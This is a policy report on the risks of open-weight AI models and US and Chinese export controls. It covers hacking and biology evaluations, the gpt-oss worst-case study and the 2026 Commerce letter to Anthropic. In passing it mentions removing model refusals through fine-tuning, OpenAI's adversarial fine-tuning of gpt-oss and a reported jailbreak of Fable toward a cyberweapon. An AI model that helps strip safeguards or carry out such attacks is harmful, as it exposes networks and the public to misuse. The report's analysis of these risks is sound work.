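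This is stronger evidence than a score on a simulated network because the software was real and current. It also helps show how easily people can defend themselves. Firefox's developers could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, though they can't make everyone install them. Companies with slower updates would have more trouble.

Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. It might have done even better with that data, but removing it evidently didn't keep the model at the level of earlier open models.

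The best open model improved from the level of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 in June to that of Mythos 5 in November, with Kimi K3 in between. Each release was months behind the closed frontier. None of these steps would have looked dramatic to someone who compared each model only with its rivals at the time. According to the objection about small steps, this is how a large risk builds up.

Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face CEO Clem Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If he is right, the net risk would be lower, perhaps by a lot, but the tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi measured only how well the models attack.

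### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Researchers can't safely simulate anything like a full biological attack, so they have to infer the danger from exams, partial tasks and harmless substitutes.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues at the company describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They modified the model as an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software and plenty of computing power might. They fine-tuned it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

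Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it wasn't a substantial advance. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to Zhang. The open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

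This is the right kind of study for an open release because OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn the model into and compared the result with what attackers already had.

OpenAI's findings on gpt-oss don't carry over to the open models of late 2026, which are far more capable. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of it. The findings were reassuring partly because DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published models of similar ability. OpenAI could reasonably say that gpt-oss added little to those, but the comparison doesn't show that the three models together were harmless.

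CAISI's narrower study of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. It found that GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI left the model's refusals in place, so the results are a minimum for what a user could get.

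### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Making a biological weapon takes physical work as well as knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups then attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic material.

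AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (nearly 7%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could have been chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from a moderately lower chance of success to one more than two and a half times as high.

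The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists, but too few people finished in either group to rule out a smaller benefit. It also shows that a model's high scores on biology questions don't translate directly into lab skill for its users, which is a reason for caution about the exam results for gpt-oss.

The trial didn't compare open models with closed ones, so it gives only indirect evidence about open release. If the best models available gave novices little help in the laboratory, publishing a weaker model at that time would probably have given them little extra help. This argument doesn't extend to trained biologists, who could already do the physical work and might use a model for planning. Open models in late 2026 are also well ahead of the closed models of mid-2025, so a repeat of the trial with Kimi K3.1 Pro might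 give a different result.

### Does the advice of 2024 still hold?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being. President Biden had ordered the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in an executive order that his successor later revoked. The agency used marginal risk as its standard. It thought the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It also saw benefits in open weights, including more competition and the ability to use a model without sending data to another company. It wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

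The agency's point about thin evidence is now considerably weaker for hacking. In 2024, no open model could carry out a long attack by itself. Since then, government testers have watched one complete a simulated attack on a company network, and independent researchers have used another to break into a current browser. These tests measure ability and don't show how many more companies have been attacked because of open models. But if a government waits for those figures, the harm will already have happened, and it won't be able to recall the models.

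The agency's caution is better supported for biology. The only trial of physical laboratory work found no clear effect, and the other evidence is mostly answers to questions. But it is just as uncertain that the danger is small, because the trial used models that are now more than a year old.

An American open release adds less risk while a better Chinese model is already public. This practical argument against restriction has become stronger since 2024, when Meta, an American company, published many of the leading open models and American rules might have held back the open frontier. The leading open models are now Chinese. If Washington had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo in December 2026, anyone who wanted a more capable open model could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro.

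The agency's plan also depended on someone deciding what evidence would be enough to act on. Zhang observes that governments recognise restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear mechanism for adopting it. Without one, monitoring is of little use, because the decision to restrict a model has to come before its weights are published. The lag between closed and open models does give governments some warning. Mythos 5 showed in June what an open model would be able to do in November, and tests of today's best closed models probably offer a rough forecast of what open models will be able to do in mid-2027.

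## How have US export controls treated the two kinds of model?

The Commerce Department has twice put export controls on AI models. In January 2025 it issued a rule on the weights of the largest closed models but never enforced it. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to two closed models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Neither measure covered published weights.

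### What the AI Diffusion Rule covered

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad, including technical knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them and keeps a list of controlled items. In the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to this list under the code 4E091. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips.

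Category 4E091 covered the weights of any model trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The total included both pre-training and fine-tuning. Officials chose compute as a reasonable proxy for performance and said they would consider better measures if any appeared. They saw no point in controlling smaller models because these were already stored all over the world and foreign developers could supply them anyway. They expected the next generation of models, at or above this threshold, to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

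The bureau also tried to stop developers from using distillation to get under the threshold. If more than a tenth of a student model's training used unpublished data from one teacher, the student's developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the teacher was closed, but not if it was open, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A small model distilled heavily from a closed frontier model would therefore have counted as a frontier model. But a short fine-tuning run on a teacher's answers would usually have stayed below the one-tenth cutoff.

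Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. The bureau presumed against granting one unless the destination was one of 18 listed allies and partners. Under an exception, companies based in the United States or those 18 places could hold the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. This applied almost anywhere, but not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau also claimed authority over closed weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

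The bureau wanted people abroad to keep using the most advanced American models through apps and APIs, and it put no new restrictions on either. It was concerned instead with where the model weights were stored.

### Why Commerce spared open weights

A note to category 4E091 excluded all "published" weights. It applied the general exclusion in section 734.7 of the regulations, which puts technology and software outside export control once they are public without restriction. Requiring a licence to export what anyone can already download would achieve very little. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exclusion also reflects First Amendment values of free access to information.

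The bureau also gave policy reasons. It knew of no open model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because closed laboratories kept their more efficient training methods to themselves. It also saw benefits in open weights. Small research groups used them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation apps on them. Officials thought these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, and promised to continue monitoring, as the NTIA had advised in 2024.

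The exclusion for published weights is hard to reconcile with the bureau's reasons for controlling closed ones. The bureau feared that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that nobody could then stop further copies. Publishing an equally capable model gives everyone the same permanent use. The exclusion had no upper limit on compute or capability, although in January 2025 the bureau could argue that open models were weaker. A developer that trained a model with $10^{27}$ operations would have needed a licence to sell the weights to one company in India, unless it had already published them for anyone to download.

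### How each open release would have narrowed the control

A further note exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. The exemption applied even to closed models above the $10^{26}$ threshold, according to the bureau's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

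The regulation itself expressed the comparison in training compute. Officials would take the most advanced published model, as judged by a range of widely used benchmarks. They would then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Call that number $C_{\text{open}}$. A closed model trained with $C$ operations needed a licence only if

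$$C \geq \max(10^{26},\; C_{\text{open}}).$$

Suppose that three closed models were trained using $1.5$, $3$ and $8 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and Commerce controls all three. Someone then publishes an open-weight model that would take $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to match. This raises the control threshold to that number, and the smallest closed model becomes free to export. If another open-weight model later raises the threshold to $5 \times 10^{26}$, Commerce controls only the largest. The bureau specified that the threshold should not fall as training methods improved, so closed models that became free to export would have stayed free.

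The nationality of the open model made no difference. If the rule had been in force in November 2026, Moonshot could have freed weaker American closed models from control by publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Raschka's figures, a closed model had reached Kimi's general score only 64 days earlier, so the control might have covered little more than closed models released in the previous few months. This is partly reasonable, since guarding a model's weights is pointless if Moonshot gives away a better model. But an average over many benchmarks could also have freed a closed model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking.

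The conversion into compute could also have erred in the other direction. By the $6ND$ rule, a model of Kimi K3.1 Pro's shape would need about 160 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach $10^{26}$ operations. If Moonshot published a method that needed far fewer tokens, $C_{\text{open}}$ might be below the threshold. Read literally, the regulation would then have continued to control closed models that Kimi had overtaken, contrary to the press release.

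### Fine-tuned open models

A company that downloads an open model, trains it further and keeps the result to itself has made a closed model. The bureau didn't want ordinary fine-tuning to bring such models under control. It therefore allowed extra training of up to $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The explanation printed before the regulation gives the first figure as $2 \times 10^{25}$.)

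If a company adds $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations of training to an open model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$, the total passes $10^{26}$, but the addition is within the allowance and the company needs no licence. If it adds $4 \times 10^{25}$, it needs a licence to send the weights abroad, unless a better open model has appeared in the meantime. It could also publish its version, since published models are exempt.

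Removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning takes only a tiny fraction of this compute, so the allowance covered dangerous as well as harmless fine-tuning. Even without the allowance, a criminal who had privately modified an open model was unlikely to apply for an export licence.

### Withdrawal without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

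The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule a year and a half later, in November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign companies' remote use of American chips. The bureau confirmed there that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the control on weights had existed for nearly two years without anyone having to comply with it.

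### The letter of 12 June 2026

Commerce next tried to control two closed models that Anthropic had just released: Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for a named export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that a new rule normally requires. According to Just Security, Commerce had used them fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China.

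This letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

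*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the government's and Anthropic's very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, described a jailbreak of Fable that made a cyberweapon usable. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

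Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein thought the facts were still unclear.

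Members of Congress soon asked for an explanation. In a letter dated 18 June, they said the action appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *letter to commerce department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

Anthropic and the government meanwhile held daily talks, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. The restrictions on Fable 5, the less capable model, stayed. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved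 partners.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

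### Is using a hosted model an export?

Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June, which let lawyers check its legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

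Section 744.22 fits the letter poorly. The section concerns a defined set of countries, as the Harvard Law Review points out, while the letter required the same licence for every foreign national, whether a Canadian using Fable to draft contracts or a Russian intelligence officer.

The larger dispute is whether using a hosted model involves an export. In the ordinary sense, a company exports something by sending or taking it out of the country. When a customer in Toronto uses Fable, only the model's answer goes to Canada.

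Commerce also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer from India, the law can treat this as an export to India even though nothing has left California. This applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreign person. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. It also explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology hasn't been revealed.

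Fable's users type requests and get answers, but they don't see the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat this access as a release. If it isn't a release, Commerce had no authority on this ground to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States.

Commerce's earlier practice also counts against the letter. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access to controlled technology. The vote suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked this authority,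 although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

Commerce's case is much stronger for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the actual technology, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. A letter limited to the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, but Rozenshtein notes that it might also have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

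### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government could answer that hosted access slowly releases the technology, because a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by distillation without taking its weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this.

The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code. Programmers write software as source code, and computers run it as object code, which people mostly can't read. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to source code with great effort, but the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. On this reasoning, answering a question shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

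This seems a good reply in the case of ordinary users, since someone who asks Fable for help with a contract isn't extracting anything. Even a successful distiller doesn't get Anthropic's weights, though it may get much of the benefit. Distillation would be a better argument for licensing bulk access by particular companies than for banning all foreign nationals. The object-code comparison is also limited, because the provision concerns deemed exports and doesn't settle what happens when the customer is abroad.

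Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items. The control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", so sending a customer abroad detailed instructions for writing such a program might be an export. But that entry exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, which cover much of what security staff would want from Fable.

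The letter instead named the two models, without identifying any kind of answer or the controlled items that an answer might help someone build. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous answers. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about whether they could.

Commerce's position therefore looks weak when applied to ordinary customers and fairly strong when applied to people with access to the weights. A judge might still hesitate to overrule the department on national security.

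### The lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued the federal government in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Mayer Brown adds that Legion had employees in Canada.

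Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. It also claimed protection under the emergency law's ban on controls on "informational materials". That claim is related to the question of whether the Constitution protects weights as speech.

No court seems to have ruled on these arguments as of early December 2026. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to cancel. Legion can reply that Commerce could send a similar letter at any time. If the court dismisses the case because the controls were withdrawn, it will not decide what "release" means.

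### One letter for a closed model, none for an open one

The 2025 rule and the 2026 letter treated hosted access in opposite ways, but neither restricted published weights.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence from $10^{26}$ operations, with exceptions | Licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Hosted access for foreign nationals | Free | Licence |
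| Foreign employees of American developers | Exempt | Licence at first; exempt for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Published weights | Excluded | Not covered |
| Enforcement | None | 12 to 30 June 2026 |

Commerce stopped the closed models with a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed it and that no such review was needed. S&P Global (2026) contrasts this with ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. Kessler also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they released models without going through the government's voluntary framework.

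Those export control tools don't work on a model whose weights have been published. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July, the exclusion for published material put them outside the regulations, even though British and American testers had just seen the model complete a simulated attack. Even without the exclusion, the Commerce Department could at most have made American sites delete the weights.

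Controlling closed models more tightly has some merit. They are usually the most capable, so the government can act where a new danger first appears. A mistake is also fairly easy to correct, as it was when Anthropic's customers regained access to Fable.

However, the benefit of a ban doesn't last long if open models catch up. Even if Commerce had kept the ban on Mythos 5, foreign attackers could have had a model of similar hacking ability by November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

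The difference may also give developers a reason to publish their models. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to publish just to avoid a letter, because they would be giving away what they sell. The incentive might matter more to a company like Amazon, which can publish a model and still earn money by hosting it.

### Could Commerce require a licence before first publication?

The exclusion for published material doesn't apply to a model's weights before the developer first uploads them. Weights are also much closer than a chatbot's answers to what export controls usually cover, and posting them publicly gives them to people in China and Russia, along with everyone else. In this respect, a letter stopping an upload would have a firmer basis than the one sent to Anthropic.

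Uploading the weights also makes them public. Under the current regulations, the developer could argue that it is publishing, which needs no licence, and that published weights are outside Commerce's authority. Commerce could argue that the licence requirement was already in force when the developer sent the file abroad. Nobody has tested either argument for a frontier model, and a developer that relied on the exclusion after receiving a letter would be taking a serious risk.

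Commerce would probably need a new rule to clearly require its approval before the weights of certain models are released. It could amend its regulations so that the exclusion for published material doesn't cover those weights until it has approved their release. It would also have to put the weights back on the control list, since it has rescinded 4E091. Mayer Brown mentions a temporary category, 0Y521, that Commerce could use to publish a common standard for models of concern.

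The Diffusion Rule gives some reason to think that officials believed they could control open weights. They wrote that they were not "today" imposing such controls and that the benefits of publication without a licence "currently" outweighed the risks, so they presented the lack of controls as a policy choice. Encryption also provides a precedent, because the regulations treat encryption software differently from other software based on what it does, regardless of the information it contains. Commerce could make the same argument about weights, since people seldom download them to read rather than run.

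The Export Control Reform Act, especially its section on emerging technologies, might give Commerce the authority to require a licence to publish open weights. The emergency-powers law is a poorer choice because it protects informational materials. Under either law, developers would probably challenge the requirement as a restraint on speech. An act of Congress that named open weights and set a standard for refusing a licence would remove much of the doubt about Commerce's powers, though it couldn't override the Constitution. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should create a proper framework if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off. The case for a framework is at least as strong when the government is deciding whether to allow a release that nobody can reverse.

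The rule would also have to define which models need such a licence. A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations might miss an efficient model like Kimi, while a test of hacking ability would require developers to hand over their models before release. The bureau would need time to decide, but it would also need a deadline, because otherwise it could block a release by never answering.

The licence would mainly bind American developers. Commerce could claim authority over foreign weights trained on chips made with American technology, as it did in the Diffusion Rule, and threaten to cut off a company that published them without permission. But Moonshot is in China and could still upload its weights.

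## How would China's draft export controls treat open releases?

Unlike the US government, the Chinese government can stop Moonshot from uploading a model. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls that would cover the largest Chinese models. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment.

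The ministries want to prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26, which would need an export licence. For example, a commerce ministry spokesperson said in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that AI-driven generation of malicious code would be prohibited and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibitions would also cover large models trained on key sensitive national data and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

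### Which models would need a licence?

An annex to the announcement sets the technical limits. As Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) explains, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its developer used at least $10^{26}$ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters (in practice, weights).
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

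EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports the same tests. The ministry hasn't named any models the draft would cover, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, seems to qualify by size. It may well fall below the compute threshold, as it might have under the AI Diffusion Rule, which set the same one. If so, only the size test would cover it, and a developer could easily avoid that test by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights.

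The ranking test could cover a smaller model that is unusually good. But a developer can't know a model's rank until training is over, and the rank may change in the weeks before release. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that the rankings may concern performance, use or efficiency, but the draft doesn't say which. If use counts, the test could cover cheap models well behind the frontier. By mid-November, Chinese models had led weekly use for 29 weeks on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

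A model restricted only by its rank would become free to export once enough models from any country surpassed it. The limits on size and compute would stay until the ministry changed them. The spokesperson promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but gave no formula like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have raised the American threshold as open models improved.

### Services, installed copies and open releases

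The ministry's main criterion is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The draft controls on large models would not cover hosted access, so foreign customers could use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app without the developer needing a licence. They would also not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export. A Chinese company would need a licence to install one in a Brazilian bank's data centre. It could get an automatic licence if it used its own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risks easier to control. Many cases will fall between these two. EconoTimes relays a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on servers owned by foreign companies. A developer that rents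 such servers to sell hosted access provides an exempt service but also moves its weights abroad.

Open releases would also get automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, calls this "simplified licensing". The spokesperson's phrase means roughly that a company can export as soon as it reports. Token Runner points out that new open releases are not exempt, because the developer still has to go to the ministry first. The spokesperson said only that the system would "basically" work this way, and didn't explain when the ministry might refuse or how long it could take.

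The draft excludes technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so the controls would no longer apply after publication. Chinese officials call such releases "open source", which for AI models mostly means open weights, according to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The exclusion therefore probably covers models like Kimi.

It's less clear how the draft would treat a private version of a public model. A Chinese company might, for example, fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro for a foreign bank and install the result there. The altered weights wouldn't be public, and there would still be 2.8 trillion of them. The AI Diffusion Rule included an allowance for cases like this, but the spokesperson didn't mention one.

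The proposed ban on technology for generating malicious code could be a bigger problem for open developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in the British government's hacking tests, so it can presumably write malicious programs. If the ministry decided that such a model contained prohibited technology, its developer couldn't get an automatic licence, because companies can't export prohibited technology at all. The ministry probably means specialised attack systems, but officials may find it harder to distinguish these from general-purpose models as open models get better at hacking.

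### Registration since October

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. It also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

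The company has to state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. These questions suit a sale to one customer, but a developer that posts weights for anyone to download can't usefully answer most of them.

The ministry has nevertheless accepted registrations for open releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had done so for some of its models. The account also said companies could continue selling their models "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

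Registration isn't a licence, so press reports that the two companies had received clearance or approval went too far. Both companies finished the process within about a week, which suggests the ministry wasn't using it to hold up open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the duty was in force. Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October, when the public could still comment.

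### One model under both systems

Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights. In a hypothetical American case, a company does the same with an equally capable model after receiving a letter like the one the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June.

| What the company does | Chinese draft | American letter and regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Sells hosted access to foreigners | No licence | Licence |
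| Installs the weights on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence | Legally untested; no licence required so far |
| Leaves the published weights online | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |

For the first twelve days, Moonshot can sell to customers worldwide, while the American company has to shut out every foreign national. On the day of publication, the Chinese rules become the stricter ones, though the difference is smaller. Moonshot has to report to its government and get an automatic licence, while the American company can argue that publishing needs no permission.

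Commerce feared what foreigners might do with Anthropic's models, even through a hosted service, while the Chinese ministries are more concerned with where the technology ends up. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the ministries' approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

The Chinese spokesperson also cited security, saying that hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure, defence companies or government systems. The draft's exemptions don't fit this concern very well. A foreign attacker could rent Kimi as a hosted service, although Moonshot could close the account. An open release would give the same attacker a permanent copy, and the ministry plans to license such releases automatically.

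The Chinese draft differs less from the AI Diffusion Rule than from the June letter. The rule also left hosted access unrestricted and controlled the movement of weights. Oddly, both also treat public release more leniently than supply to a single customer. Under the draft, a developer would need an ordinary licence to supply a restricted model to one foreign bank, but only an automatic licence to release it publicly. A Chinese company whose foreign customers want to run its model themselves might therefore find it easier to publish the weights.

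### Does Beijing favour open releases?

Chinese officials had considered stricter measures. On 7 July Reuters reported that they had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026) summarises the report and adds that officials might treat the theft or leak of a company's model technology as an offence under the National Security Law. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne, and the officials raised the possibility of limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, even unreleased ones. Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* described a proposal to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making advanced chips designed by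 Chinese companies.

The October draft is milder on all of these points. It would not restrict hosted access, and both open releases and chip manufacturing abroad would get automatic licences. The spokesperson said one of the government's aims was to encourage open source. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), Ren Qing, a partner at the Beijing firm Global Law Office, said the additions were limited to core and advanced technologies and wouldn't unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries.

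State media have also kept promoting open models since the draft came out. On 21 November People's Daily called Kimi K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world and reported more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. It presented them as a way for developing countries to get advanced AI cheaply. The government would have little reason to advertise these releases if it planned to end them soon.

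There is good evidence that Beijing currently prefers open release to private licensing. But the draft would give the ministry more control over open releases. A developer of a very large model would have to go to the ministry before every release, so officials could start asking questions or delaying licences without setting up a new system. They might do so if an open model helped someone attack Chinese networks, or if Chinese developers took the lead and had more to lose by giving their models away.

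### Open weights as insurance for other countries

Other countries have good reason to follow these decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Most of these countries can't realistically build replacements. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

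They therefore recommend keeping open-weight models as one hedge among several, alongside negotiated access guarantees and regional pooling of resources. They find open-weight models more capable than people commonly assume, but also more politically exposed. Their article came out in August, two months before the Chinese draft, which supports their point about exposure.

Some countries have already built on Chinese models. Developers in Singapore, for example, based SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The draft excludes weights that are already public. Even if it covered them, the developers' copy of Qwen would keep working, and they could continue to fine-tune it.

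Countries that rely on Chinese open models would have trouble replacing the next version if it weren't released. A year-old model may be adequate for translation or medical records, but it's a worse substitute in cyber defence, where attackers may be using something newer. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing models in June 2026, these countries would have missed the large improvement in hacking ability between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

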